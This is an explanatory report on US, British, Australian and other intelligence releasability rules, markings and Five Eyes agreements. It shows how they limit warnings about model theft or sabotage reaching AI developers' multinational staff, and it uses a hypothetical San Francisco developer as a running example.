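# Releasability rules for threat intelligence shared with multinational AI developers

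## What are releasability rules, and why do they matter to AI developers?

Releasability rules determine whether a particular foreign government or person may receive a piece of a government's information. Intelligence agencies routinely apply them to reports they share with allies. The rules now also matter to companies that build advanced AI, because foreign spies target these companies and the employees who would have to act on a secret warning often live in different countries and have different citizenships.

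Suppose an American intelligence agency learns that a foreign service is preparing to steal an AI developer's models. The agency knows which servers the thieves plan to use because it is reading the foreign service's messages. The developer has its headquarters in San Francisco. Half of its security team works there and half in London, and its models run in data centers in several countries, some of which belong to other firms. Releasability rules determine who may receive the warning, and they treat each of the following four people differently, though all four could help stop the theft. The head of security is an American who has never held a clearance. Her deputy in London, who is on duty when it is night in California, is British. One of the engineers in San Francisco is an Indian citizen. The manager of a data center in Australia works for the firm that owns it, not for the developer.

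### Classification, clearance and need to know

President Obama's Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009), sets the basic American terms. The Congressional Research Service (2022) noted that neither the first Trump nor the Biden administration had issued a new order on the subject by August 2022.

Under the order, officials may classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. They must be able to describe the damage that a leak could do to national security, and the information must fall into one of eight categories. One category covers intelligence activities, sources and methods, and a warning to an AI developer would usually belong there. The target's name may not be secret, but the agency is protecting its access to the foreign service's messages, which would end as soon as that service suspected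 a leak. Under the same rules, the logs that a developer keeps of its own network belong to the company, so if its engineers find the intruder themselves, classification does not stop them from telling London.

The order defines three levels by the harm that officials expect from unauthorized disclosure: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The level does not determine which nationalities may read a document. Officials can share a Secret report with an ally while keeping a Confidential one from all foreigners.

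To see classified information, a person must have been judged eligible by an agency (what people usually mean by a clearance), have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and have a need to know. Under the order, a need to know means that someone in the executive branch has determined that the recipient requires the information "to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function". A company that wants to protect its trade secrets does not obviously qualify. An official would have to regard the company's defense as help with the government's own work, such as counterintelligence (detecting and thwarting foreign spies). An official could reasonably take that view of a leading AI developer, but the company cannot make the determination itself.

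The originator of a piece of information is the agency or government that produced it. Since mid-2010, the default within the United States has been that an agency holding another agency's report may pass it to other agencies, and to certain bodies outside the federal government, without asking the originator. The originator can override this default by marking the document. Markings that narrow the audience are called caveats, and a national caveat limits information to one country's citizens or officials.

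Originators can be foreign. If the tip about the developer came from a British service, Britain is the originator, and American officials must protect the report at least as strictly as Britain requires. The United States exchanges intelligence most closely with the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, in a partnership called the Five Eyes, but each of the five governments can still withhold documents from the others.

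### Disclosure and release

*Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, a 2013 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, distinguishes between disclosing intelligence to foreigners and releasing it to them. Disclosure means showing or telling them the intelligence, in any medium, without leaving a copy. Release means giving it to them to keep. An official who lets a British counterpart read a page and then takes it back has disclosed the page, while one who sends it by secure email has released it.

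A developer can act on a warning that a foreign intelligence service is courting staff in a particular research group after only hearing it in conversation. But someone has to load a list of four hundred hostile internet addresses into network monitoring software, so technical warnings are useful mostly as copies, which are harder for the originator to control.

### Country, company and person

Whether information may go to a country, to a company and to a person are three separate decisions, though discussions of "sharing with industry" often treat them as one. Different officials make these decisions on different grounds, and approval of one does not guarantee approval of the others.

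The country decision concerns governments. Under the directive, American policy is to share intelligence with foreign governments when the law allows it and the national interest clearly favors it. The official who approves a release must find that the recipient is likely to protect the intelligence adequately and unlikely to use it against American interests. If the originator's permission is needed, the originator should generally answer a routine request within seven working days. That is a long time during an intrusion, but officials can ask for a faster reply in exceptional cases.

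Some intelligence is harder to share, whatever its value. The directive does not cover intelligence from surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act unless the act or its special court permits sharing it. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, a research organization that follows government secrecy, companion guidance also bars sharing certain categories with foreign governments. These include intelligence received from another government through a liaison relationship and nonpublic intelligence about a "U.S. person." A report that names an American engineer whom a foreign service has approached might therefore be unsuitable even for a close ally until someone removes the name.

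Approval to release a report to a country does not by itself allow a company there to receive it. The directive defines "foreign entities" as governments and their components, international organizations and coalitions of states, plus any others that the Director of National Intelligence designates. By default, the definition excludes foreign nationals and contractors with no tie to a state. So if an official decides that the United Kingdom may have a report, the approval covers the British government but not the London office of an AI company. British officials could share the report with the company only under their own rules and within any limits the American originator set.

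For companies, the decision starts with Obama's order, which lets agencies pass classified information to a "U.S. entity". That term includes private firms that serve as part of the nation's critical infrastructure, but the order does not name AI developers. A firm usually also needs a facility clearance to hold classified documents. This clearance is a government finding about that particular company or site, and foreign ownership can block it. Approval for a parent company does not automatically extend to its subsidiary abroad, because a corporate group does not count as a single recipient.

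The order's three conditions for an individual's access do not include citizenship, but other US rules restrict access for non-citizens. Those who work for contractors can get access only through a narrow exception, the limited access authorization.

In the San Francisco case, the head of security raises no foreign-disclosure problem, but she cannot read the report until an agency has found her eligible and accepted her need to know. Her deputy can be a citizen of the United States' closest ally and still be ineligible, because the approved recipient is the ally's government and he is not part of it. The Indian engineer works in the same American office but is still a foreign national. Australia's membership in the Five Eyes does little to help the data center manager, because he works for a company that no government has approved. An American with a full clearance who worked in London would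 face a different obstacle, because officials who send classified information outside the government must ensure protection equivalent to the government's own, and an ordinary office does not provide it.

The developer cannot fix any of this internally. Only government officials may make foreign disclosure and release decisions, which the directive describes as "inherently U.S. governmental functions". A security chief who receives a secret briefing therefore has no authority to repeat it on a call with London.

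### Where the developers are

Google DeepMind shows that the invented company is not an extreme case. DeepMind began in London in 2010. According to an older DeepMind profile, Google bought it in 2014 and it is part of the Alphabet group. It has since merged with Google Brain, another of Google's AI teams, to form Google DeepMind. About 2,000 of its people work in the United Kingdom, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. Google DeepMind's *Careers* page lists jobs in ten places. Seven are outside the United States: London, Montreal and Toronto, which are in Five Eyes countries, and Paris, Zurich, Tokyo and Bangalore, which are not.

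Whether a unit like this counts as foreign depends on which country's agency is sharing the intelligence. An American agency would see the London researchers as foreigners working for an American group, while a British agency would see them as a domestic workforce with a foreign owner. If the British agency restricted a report to British readers, a cleared researcher in London might receive it when the parent company's security staff in California did not.

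Anthropic looks more conventional on paper. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives Delaware as its place of incorporation and San Francisco as its principal office. But when Anthropic (2025) announced plans for offices in Paris and Munich, it already listed offices in London, Dublin, Zurich, Tokyo, Seoul and Bengaluru. London is the only one of those eight cities in a Five Eyes country. The foreign offices are not only for sales. *Anthropic Expands Dublin Footprint, Creates 200 Jobs* (Bowden, 2026) reported that the 200 jobs planned for Dublin include engineering posts.

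OpenAI, also based in San Francisco, has its European headquarters in Dublin and is making London its largest research hub outside the United States, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026). It had about 30 researchers in London in February 2026 and some 200 staff in total there by April, and an office for 544 is due to open in 2027, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. These numbers are still modest, but OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told City AM that the London researchers would "own key components" of its most advanced research. A thief could get something valuable from them, so warnings ought to reach them.

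Computing sites complicate matters further because the firm that runs a building may be foreign to the country where it stands. Anthropic has signed its first Australian lease, for a planned 2.16-gigawatt site near Brisbane that should start work in 2027, according to Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre*. The site will be a very large target on allied soil. In West Virginia, Anthropic agreed to spend $45 billion over six years on capacity at a campus owned by Nscale, a London firm, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*. Other new American data centers for the company will belong to Macquarie, an Australian financial group, and GIC, a Singaporean state investor, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*. If an agency learned of a plan to sabotage one of these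 American sites, the people best placed to check the doors and the cooling system might work for a foreign-owned company.

OpenAI's plans show how quickly the locations of AI infrastructure change. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens London office with room for over 500 employees* reports that the company paused its main British data center project in April 2026 over energy costs and regulation, though talks with its partner Nscale continued. Large AI sites are also being built outside the Five Eyes. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that the first phase of the campus in the United Arab Emirates, two buildings totaling 200 megawatts, was complete by December 2026.

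### What a developer could use

Threat intelligence is information about who may attack an organization, how, and with what signs of intrusion. For an AI developer, the simplest kind is a name. In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory, listed in NSA (2026), on Chinese firms that "distill" American models, meaning that they covertly use a model's answers to improve a model of their own. *NSA, FBI & CISA Issue Advisory on China-Based AI Distillation Campaigns* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the advisory named six China-based companies, so names at that level can evidently be public. A developer can use a name to decide whose accounts to examine, but not to find where an intruder already is. For that, defenders need technical signs, such as the addresses an attacker uses or the traces its software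 leaves. Agencies are often least willing to release these, because an attacker who learns that they are known can change them.

Companies find it harder to detect the recruitment of insiders on their own. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the NSA considers the labs' people, as well as their models and research, targets of foreign intelligence services. H. R. McMaster, a former US national security adviser, told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that shifting resources to counterterrorism after 2001 had drawn attention away from China's efforts to embed spies in American firms (*Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, Defense One, 2026). A warning about such recruitment may concern a single employee in a foreign office, and the manager who has to deal with it probably works there too.

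Attackers can also reach a developer through the companies that make its equipment. A CrowdStrike study reported by Claims Journal (2026) found that technology, defined to include hardware and semiconductor firms, was the most targeted industry in the year to March 2026. The security company did not identify the victims. After an attack through a supplier, the developer and the supplier, often foreign itself, would both need to know that the supplier had been breached and which machines were affected.

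### General rules and secret practice

No published releasability rule appears to deal specifically with AI developers. Defense One reported that the White House has told national security agencies to help protect advanced American AI but, as of July 2026, had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for it like the one in its orders on quantum technology. Officials therefore work with general rules written with allied governments, defense contractors and infrastructure operators in mind. They have to interpret those rules to apply them to an AI company, and much of that interpretation is not public.

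Even the general rules have been slow to become public. The 2013 directive was released only after someone requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, and the Federation of American Scientists knew of no earlier publication of the policy the directive replaced. The Federation ranks relationships between intelligence services among the "least publicly documented areas of U.S. intelligence policy". Companies can add little, because employees who receive classified warnings through the normal route sign a nondisclosure agreement first.

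## What do the markings on a US intelligence report allow?

In the San Francisco case, the American agency would probably write up its warning as a report, with a line of capital letters at the top and bottom of every page. This banner line shows how secret the report is and who may receive it. Officials take the wording from the *Intelligence Community Markings System Register and Manual* (2016), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The manual lists the markings that American intelligence agencies may use, apart from some kept in an unpublished register.

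Suppose the agency produces two versions of the warning, one marked SECRET//NOFORN and the other SECRET//REL TO USA, FVEY. The agency could give the REL TO version to the British government, but it could share the NOFORN version only with Americans. Neither marking would allow it to send the report directly to the developer's London office.

### Reading a banner line

SECRET is the classification level, which writers must spell out in full. A double slash separates categories of marking, and writers leave out any that do not apply. A report based on intercepted messages might need a longer banner, such as TOP SECRET//SI//NOFORN. SI stands for special intelligence, a category for intercepted communications. A reader of such a report needs both a Top Secret clearance and a separate approval, called a read-in.

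NOFORN means "not releasable to foreign nationals". It covers foreign governments and organizations as well as individuals, and it makes no exception for close allies, so neither the developer's British deputy nor its Indian engineer may see the report. It doesn't open the report to every American either. On the agencies' shared computer systems, ODNI requires readers of NOFORN material to have both an American affiliation and a tie to a federal, state or local government body.

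REL TO is short for "authorized for release to". The list that follows always starts with USA and must include at least one foreign country or international body. The code FVEY covers the Five Eyes, and ACGU covers the same group without New Zealand. Officials must treat the report as NOFORN for any country not on the list. The agency could give the REL TO version to Australia but not to Japan or France, where some developers also have offices.

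### Why the banner can be stricter than the paragraphs

Each paragraph also has its own marking, called a portion mark, in parentheses before the first word. Portion marks are abbreviated, so (S//NF) means Secret and NOFORN, and (U) means unclassified. Titles, tables, charts and bullet points need portion marks too.

Officials write the banner using the highest classification level and the most restrictive release marking in the document. Suppose the warning has three paragraphs. One explains how the agency reads the foreign service's messages and is marked (S//NF). Another lists the four hundred hostile addresses and is marked (S//REL TO USA, FVEY). The last summarizes press reports and is marked (U). The banner has to be SECRET//NOFORN, even though defenders most need the list of addresses and the originator has already approved it for release to four allied governments.

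A report can have a NOFORN banner when none of its paragraphs is NOFORN. If one paragraph is releasable only to Australia and another only to Japan, neither country may receive the whole report, so its banner is NOFORN. The banner is also NOFORN when a classified paragraph with no release marking appears beside a releasable one. If the paragraphs' release lists overlap, the banner includes only the countries on every list.

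An official cannot forward a NOFORN report to the British, but may be able to extract the paragraph of addresses and send it under its own marking. Otherwise, someone may have to write a tearline, a version of the intelligence that is safe to share with a wider audience.

### Five markings and who can change them

The definitions below come from the manual and from ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls*, a companion guide to the release markings.

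| Marking | What officials may do | Who can widen the audience |
|---|---|---|
| NOFORN | Share with no foreign government, organization or person | The originator |
| REL TO | Give copies to the listed countries and international bodies | The originator |
| RELIDO | Nothing abroad until an authorized official decides | A senior disclosure official, without asking the originator |
| DISPLAY ONLY | Show or describe the information to the listed recipients, who keep no copy | The originator |
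| ORCON | Share with recipients on the original distribution list and others whom the originator has approved in advance | The originator |

RELIDO, short for "releasable by information disclosure official", means that the originator lets such an official decide whether to release the information. The marking is not itself permission to release it. ODNI strongly encourages agencies to use RELIDO because it saves a round of consultation. According to the National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*, allied personnel who work inside the NSA under its director's control may see certain RELIDO material without a separate review. They have this access because of their government work, and it does not cover signals intelligence or classified military information.

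RELIDO is also the default for a classified report created since June 28, 2010 if it has no release marking or other restriction on its distribution. Officials must treat older unmarked reports as NOFORN, along with newer ones that have some other restriction but no release marking. Information that arrives from a foreign government without a release marking also becomes NOFORN in a finished American report, unless the source country or the originating agency has approved its release.

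DISPLAY ONLY suits a briefing better than a list of addresses because the material must remain under American control. If a computer system cannot stop the reader from copying the file, ODNI wants the system to block foreign access.

ORCON, short for "originator controlled", restricts Americans as well as foreigners. If the FBI receives an ORCON report from another agency, it generally needs that agency's permission before briefing a developer. An originator can combine ORCON with REL TO, so that the allies on the original distribution list receive the report but nobody may pass it on without the originator's permission. A looser version, ORCON-USGOV, pre-approves sharing within the executive branch but not with companies.

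Another marking, PROPIN, covers material that a company, such as an AI developer, has provided on the understanding that the government will protect it as a trade secret. Officials may not pass such material outside the federal government, even to contractors, unless the originator and the company both agree. A developer that reported a break-in on these terms could keep the details from its competitors, but this might also delay a warning to them.

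Officials who reuse marked information must copy the markings into the new document, and they may not remove an originator's marking without the originator's approval. Once the originator has cleared a report for a new recipient, a foreign disclosure officer can change the release marking. The officer must do this before the report leaves the US government and must keep a version with the original markings. Anyone authorized to hold a report may challenge a marking that looks wrong, but a company that never received the report cannot use that procedure.

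### Keeping restrictions to a minimum

Intelligence Community Directive 403 (2013) requires agencies to limit restrictive markings "to the minimum necessary". The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) also wants them to write reports that they can share with foreign governments from the start. Where that is impossible, they must identify the portions that foreigners may not have and, when feasible, separate them from the rest. ODNI's *Classification and Control Markings System* (2009) already required the "least restrictive dissemination controls applicable".

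The detailed marking rules often make it harder to share intelligence with foreign partners. An analyst who copies one unmarked paragraph from a 2009 report into a new assessment will usually make the whole assessment NOFORN. The analyst can avoid this by asking the older report's originator for a release decision, but that takes time, and the directive sets no penalty for marking too strictly. Given these incentives, the criticism that agencies overuse NOFORN is plausible.

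### Who makes the release decision

The directive almost creates a presumption in favor of sharing. But officials must find that a release is lawful and in the national interest, and they must expect it to bring an identifiable benefit to the United States. They also need a specific purpose and should generally limit how long the sharing lasts. An ally's or a company's need for a warning is not enough by itself to justify a release.

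Each agency head appoints a senior foreign disclosure and release authority, who can delegate decisions in writing to foreign disclosure officers. Even an FBI agent who knows a developer well cannot approve a release without that authority.

The marking determines what the officer can do. If the report is REL TO and the country is on the list, the originator has already agreed to its release. If it is RELIDO, or falls under the RELIDO default, the agency that holds the report can decide without asking the originator. In most other cases, the officer has to ask the originator.

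The directive provides only for requests from US government organizations, so a developer that wanted its London staff warned would need an agency to make the request for it. An originator that refuses a request must explain why in writing. The requesting agency can then suggest different wording, and the originator has to explore whether it would work. If the two agencies still disagree, the Director of National Intelligence makes the final decision.

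### What the officer has to weigh

ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* gives examples of how sharing might benefit the United States. It might support an alliance, bring useful information in return, help American counterintelligence, or serve a security policy set by the President, the Vice President or the National Security Council. A warning that helped Britain stop spies from stealing an American company's model would easily qualify. If the target were a British company with no American owner, the officer might have to justify sharing by the value of the alliance or the hope of receiving intelligence in return.

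To provide adequate protection, a recipient must safeguard the intelligence about as strongly as the United States does and use it only for the stated purpose. The recipient may not pass it to another government "or any other party" without the originating agency's approval. Officials can consult counterintelligence assessments or the views of the US embassy. In exceptional cases, they may accept weaker safeguards if the expected benefit outweighs the damage a leak would do.

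Some material is ineligible even if sharing it would be beneficial. In addition to the limits on nonpublic information about Americans, ODNI excludes grand jury evidence unless Justice Department guidelines permit its release. Intelligence from another government is ineligible until that government consents, so the US could share a British tip with Australia once Britain agreed.

Other material generally needs approval from the Director of National Intelligence, who may refer the case to the National Security Council. This material includes anything that would identify a particular source, endanger a collection operation by revealing it, or expose the most sensitive details of a collection system. The paragraph about reading the foreign service's messages would almost certainly need this approval, which is a good reason to remove it.

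The director must also usually approve the release of intelligence about the recipient country itself, unless that country helped to obtain it, consented to its collection or asked for it. A report that a British researcher in London was working for a hostile service might fall under this rule, in which case Britain could wait longer for it than for a list of hostile addresses.

### Standing arrangements and coordination

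ODNI's *Procedures for Foreign Disclosure and Release Requiring Interagency Coordination* allows an agency to release intelligence under a standing arrangement that specifies topics, classification levels and other limits. Releases within those limits generally need no further coordination. To add a topic or a country, the agency needs approval from the Director of National Intelligence, coordination with the CIA and a foreign policy review by the State Department. For smaller changes, it only has to give the CIA, the State Department, ODNI and other affected agencies five business days' notice.

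Officials could share the first warnings about AI developers quickly if the warnings fit an existing arrangement. A warning about an intrusion into a developer's network, for example, might fit one on cyber threats. If officials regarded the protection of AI models as a new topic, they would have to complete the longer process first. The guidance does not list the topics in current arrangements, so outsiders cannot tell which is more likely.

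The requirements also depend on the recipient's position. ODNI's *Procedures for Interagency Coordination Prior to Foreign Disclosure and Release* requires an agency to consult the State Department, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, among others, before it shares intelligence with ambassadors and other foreign officials of assistant secretary rank or above. This extra consultation is required because a senior official might take American analysis as a statement of US policy. The rule does not apply to senior intelligence officials, so an American agency could warn the head of a British intelligence service with less consultation than it would need to warn the minister responsible for AI.

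Classified military information follows a separate National Disclosure Policy, which Directive 403 does not cover. Under Marine Corps guidance, the commander appoints a disclosure authority in writing, and nobody else in the command can approve or refuse disclosure to foreign governments. Specialists review the material and make recommendations, and any release again goes from one government to another.

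### Emergencies

ODNI's *Criteria and Conditions for Emergency Foreign Disclosure and Release* allows an agency head, or someone the head designates, to share intelligence despite its markings when the routine process is too slow to address an imminent threat to life or a need to defend the homeland. The guidance covers events expected within 24 hours, including damage to critical infrastructure, facilities or equipment in the United States or a friendly country.

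A plot to cause an explosion at a data center tomorrow would probably qualify for this treatment. The theft of an AI model less clearly qualifies, because copying a model leaves the original and the building intact and may take weeks. Officials could argue that the theft of a very capable model threatens national defense, but the guidance does not address such a case.

Even in an emergency, the intelligence has to go through government channels. The agency should share as little as possible, remove signs of the intelligence's sources where practical and get assurances that the recipient will not pass it on. Taken literally, these conditions would let Australian officials learn of the plot but not repeat the American report to the manager of the data center. The American agency would have to clear a version for the manager, or the Australians would have to act on the warning without revealing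 it. The agency must then report the release to the originator within 24 hours if the emergency permits, and no later than 30 days.

### Why approval for a country does not cover its citizens

A report marked REL TO USA, GBR can be released to the United Kingdom, but a British citizen who works for a private company has no right to read it. ODNI defines REL TO as approval for release to the listed countries "through established foreign disclosure procedures and channels", which do not include a company's internal email. This wording fits Directive 403's narrow definition of foreign entities. The ban on passing intelligence to any other party also applies to the British government once it receives the report.

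The broader reading, that a passport from a listed country is enough to receive REL TO material, is weak today. ODNI's 2009 directive on markings could suggest it, because the directive described such material as releasable to "foreign nationals" of the listed countries. But ODNI replaced the directive in 2013, and its later guidance refers to foreign entities instead. Even under the 2009 wording, a reader of classified material would still have needed a clearance and a need to know.

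For the deputy in London to see the report, the originator normally approves its release to the United Kingdom, an American officer sends it to a British agency, and the agency asks for the originator's consent to share it with the company. British officials then decide under their own rules whether he may see it. A British engineer in the San Francisco office cannot rely on the REL TO marking either, and would need a limited access authorization.

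The Director of National Intelligence can designate additional foreign entities under Directive 403, which may offer a shortcut because the wording appears broad enough to include a developer's overseas subsidiary. No such designation for an AI developer has become public. A designated subsidiary would still have to protect the intelligence adequately.

### Whether the rules are still in force

President Obama's Executive Order 13526, the basis for the marking system, appears to remain in force. In August 2026, *Identification and Markings* in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations, still contained the marking rules that implement the order. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) issued a notice on declassification and classification guides in September 2025. No amendment to the order from 2025 or 2026 has been found.

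The status of the intelligence directives is less certain. The Federation of American Scientists dates Directive 403 and its criteria to March 2013 and the other three sets of guidance to 2014. No replacement is publicly known, but there is no public confirmation that all five were still in force in December 2026. The manual is more likely to have changed, because ODNI's rules require it to review and revise the manual at least once a year. ODNI released the December 2016 edition in 2021. Officials have probably used newer editions since, so some details of the markings may now differ.

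## What do the Five Eyes agreements and other countries' caveats allow?

The tip behind the warning to the San Francisco developer could come from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. If GCHQ intercepted the foreign service's messages and told the NSA, American officials would have to follow Britain's limits on sharing the tip as well as their own rules. Those limits come from agreements between the two governments and from caveats British officials put on their reports. No published Five Eyes agreement gives a company a right to receive intelligence.

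### What UKUSA covers

The Five Eyes partnership grew out of a British-American agreement on signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. The two governments signed the agreement, first called BRUSA and later UKUSA, on March 5, 1946, according to the NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release*. The NSA says the agreement expanded to include Canada in 1948 and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, and that it was still the foundation of British-American cooperation on signals intelligence in 2010.

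The newest public version of the main UKUSA text appears to be in the NSA's *New UKUSA Agreement* (1955). NSA and GCHQ representatives had informally agreed on this revision by October 1956, despite the document's earlier date, and they kept changes to the older agreement to a minimum. The two governments were to exchange what they got from collecting foreign communications, analyzing traffic patterns, breaking codes and translating messages. They were also to exchange foreign communications documents and equipment, and information about how foreign communications were organized.

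Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* quotes a pledge to supply signals intelligence "without request and as a matter of routine". Under the 1956 text, a government needed the other's agreement to exclude some of its intelligence. To withhold a method or technique, it only had to notify the other government and describe what it was holding back.

These rules cover only the exchange of signals intelligence and supporting material between governments. If a British agent inside the foreign service had reported the plot, UKUSA would not have obliged Britain to share the report. Even when Britain does share a tip under the agreement, the NSA receives it, not the developer.

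### Who could receive the intelligence

Britain and the United States drew up detailed rules on recipients a week before they signed the agreement. Under the *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946), officials could give signals intelligence only to people who needed it for their duties and had been "indoctrinated", which included learning where it came from. Officials had to keep the number of recipients to an absolute minimum and carry out special security checks on them. Each government also told the other which departments received the intelligence and roughly how many people in each had access.

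Under the 1956 text, an American board approved American recipients and its British counterpart approved those in the Commonwealth. Either board could approve Canadians, but recipients anywhere else needed approval from both. If companies had been eligible, the American board would have decided for the developer's San Francisco headquarters, and the British board for its London office and Australian data center. Either board could have approved an office in Toronto, but one in Tokyo or Zurich would have needed approval from both. Australia presumably approves its own recipients now.

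The 1946 regulations also limited what recipients could do with the intelligence. Before acting on an intercept, officials had to make sure that the enemy could attribute the action to something else, such as a reconnaissance flight. In peacetime, protecting the source took priority. A developer could expose a source in the same way. If it receives a list of four hundred hostile addresses and blocks them all within an hour, the foreign service using them may guess that someone is reading its messages.

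### Commercial use

The 1946 regulations forbid officials to give signals intelligence to any office or individual if it might then reach someone who could use it for "commercial competition or commercial gain or advantage". The ban covers every form of the intelligence and applies "under any circumstances". Read literally, it rules out sharing the intelligence with an AI developer, because a company that learns which of its rivals is copying its models gains a commercial advantage, even if it only wants to protect itself.

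The main Five Eyes agreement allows officials to give information from signals intelligence to commercial recipients, but only if they notify the other government and get its consent each time. The clause, headed "Dissemination and Security – Commercial", covers any "individual or agency, governmental or otherwise, that will exploit it for commercial purposes". The NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), a draft from that November, already contained the clause, which remained in the signed agreement and the 1956 revision.

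The clause is narrower than the regulations because it concerns recipients who *will* exploit the intelligence, not everyone who could. A developer that uses a warning to shut out an intruder is arguably not exploiting it commercially. But much of a leading model's commercial value depends on competitors not having it, and an agency that warned only one developer would be helping that developer over its competitors. A cautious American official would ask Britain before passing on British intercepts, and the clause allows Britain to agree.

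The current rules are secret. The 1946 ban has probably not survived in its literal form, since the five countries' agencies now issue joint public warnings that any company can read. The concern behind it is still reasonable, because an ally may not want its intelligence to help an American company compete with the ally's own companies.

### The third-party rule

Under the third-party rule, a government that receives intelligence may not pass it on without the originator's consent. Britain can therefore share intelligence with the United States and still control who else receives it.

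UKUSA applied the rule to relationships as well as individual reports. Under the NSA's 1956 text, each government needed the other's agreement before it dealt with a third party on signals intelligence, and had to share the results. The text defined third parties as "all individuals or authorities other than those of the U.S. and The Commonwealth". The San Francisco developer is American, so it arguably would not have been a third party, but its Tokyo office probably would have been. The drafters had not yet defined the Commonwealth, which India had joined in 1947. Even if India counted as part of it, the developer's Indian engineer would still have needed approval as a recipient.

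Current American rules are broader. They bar a recipient country from passing intelligence to any other party, including companies in that country. Allies can set the same condition on intelligence they send to the United States.

### General security agreements

Governments need other agreements to protect the classified information that UKUSA does not cover, such as military plans and reports from human sources. An early example, published by the U.S. State Department, is a security agreement between the American and British chiefs of staff. Each side had to keep the other's classification and get its consent before sharing the information with a third nation. Neither could use the information to manufacture nonmilitary goods. The agreement applied retroactively to information exchanged since September 1, 1939, and also covered information the two countries had developed jointly with a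 third.

The two governments reached a broader General Security Agreement in 1961. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* describes it as a rare public glimpse of the third-party rule, which the group considers an obstacle to oversight of intelligence sharing. The United States has similar agreements with Australia, Canada and New Zealand. They generally require a recipient to give information roughly the same protection as the originator does, use it only for the agreed purpose and ask before giving it to another country.

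Companies take part in these arrangements mainly as contractors. A government that buys a weapon or a computer system may have to show the supplier an ally's secrets, so it checks the supplier's security first. For example, Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Chapter 11*, a now archived chapter of Canada's industrial security manual, covers foreign disclosure, bilateral security agreements and the handling of foreign classified material. An AI developer with a classified government contract might fit this model, but one that is only the target of a theft does not, because it is not doing the work for which the ally shared the information.

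The third-party rule can delay a warning to such a company. Without the rule, though, Britain might never have sent the tip to Washington.

### How American law treats an ally's information

Under American law, the British tip is foreign government information if Britain provided it on the understanding that the United States would keep it or its source confidential. The category also includes information that American officials produce under a joint arrangement with another government, if the arrangement requires secrecy. A paper that NSA and GCHQ analysts write together can therefore count as foreign government information even if they did most of the work in Maryland.

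President Obama's order on classification presumes that unauthorized disclosure of foreign government information (FGI) would damage national security. American officials must keep the original classification marking or assign an American level that gives at least equivalent protection. In the banner of an American report, they write FGI GBR to show that it contains British information. If Britain's involvement is secret, they can write FGI alone.

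The order also makes an exception that could help a developer. Some allies have a classification level below Confidential, such as New Zealand's RESTRICTED, and the United States has no equivalent. American agencies may protect such information less strictly than Confidential material if the protection still matches the ally's own standards. They may also show it to someone who has a need to know but no clearance. A RESTRICTED warning from New Zealand might therefore reach the developer's uncleared head of security more easily than an American report would, if New Zealand agreed.

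### UK EYES ONLY

The UK government's *Government Security Classifications Policy* sets out three classifications, OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. Officials can also add a national caveat, one of the standard extra markings in the *Government Security Classifications Policy Quick Read* (updated August 2024). UK EYES ONLY is the narrowest national caveat.

Under the 2014 version of the policy, quoted in Statewatch's *Government Security Classifications April 2014*, officials need the originator's consent to send information marked with a national caveat to foreign governments, overseas contractors or international organizations. They also need consent to release it to foreign nationals, whether in the United Kingdom or abroad. Recipients named in the caveat are exempt.

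An American parent company's staff cannot see a UK EYES ONLY report unless the originator agrees. Moving an American manager to London would not help, because the restriction depends on nationality. The developer's British deputy meets that test, but he would still need the right clearance and a reason to see the report. He could not then summarize it for his superior in California, because the 2014 policy gives everyone who works with the British government, including contractors, a duty of confidentiality, and the Official Secrets Act also applies.

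British officials can also extend the caveat to other countries. A report marked UK/US EYES ONLY may go to the American government, but a French researcher in the London office still could not read it.

### Australia's two caveats

Only Australian citizens may see material marked Australian Eyes Only (AUSTEO), according to *Security Clearances for Non Australian Citizens* (2024) by AGSVA, the government's vetting agency. Foreigners cannot see it even if they hold an Australian clearance. Australia also has a slightly looser caveat for officials.

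The originator can reconsider the caveat case by case if there is a business need to share the information with a non-citizen. It can apply a different marking, or remove the sensitive details and approve the rest for release. Only the originator may release the information, even in edited form.

If Australian intelligence learned of a plan to sabotage the developer's data center and marked the report AUSTEO, the company's American head of security could not read it. The data center's manager could read it if he were an Australian citizen and met Australia's other conditions for access.

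The looser caveat, Australian Government Access Only (AGAO), lets certain Australian agencies share information with representatives of the other Five Eyes countries who are working inside those agencies on exchange, attachment or a long posting. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy amendment* extended this permission to the Department of Defence and every agency in Australia's national intelligence community. An NSA officer on a long posting to an Australian intelligence agency could therefore read an AGAO report, but an American who works for an AI developer could not, even at the company's Australian site.

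Australia reissued its Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF) in 2025 with new policies on personnel and information security, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Release 2025 and Tranche 2 of the Commonwealth Uplift Policy* (2025), so some details may have changed.

### Canada and New Zealand

Canadian Eyes Only restricts information to Canadian citizens. Canada has published less about this caveat than Australia has about AUSTEO. The Government of Canada's *Standard on the security of Cabinet Confidences* does not automatically make Cabinet papers Canadian Eyes Only, and non-citizens may have access to some of them. Even very sensitive Canadian documents can therefore be open to foreigners if they do not carry the caveat.

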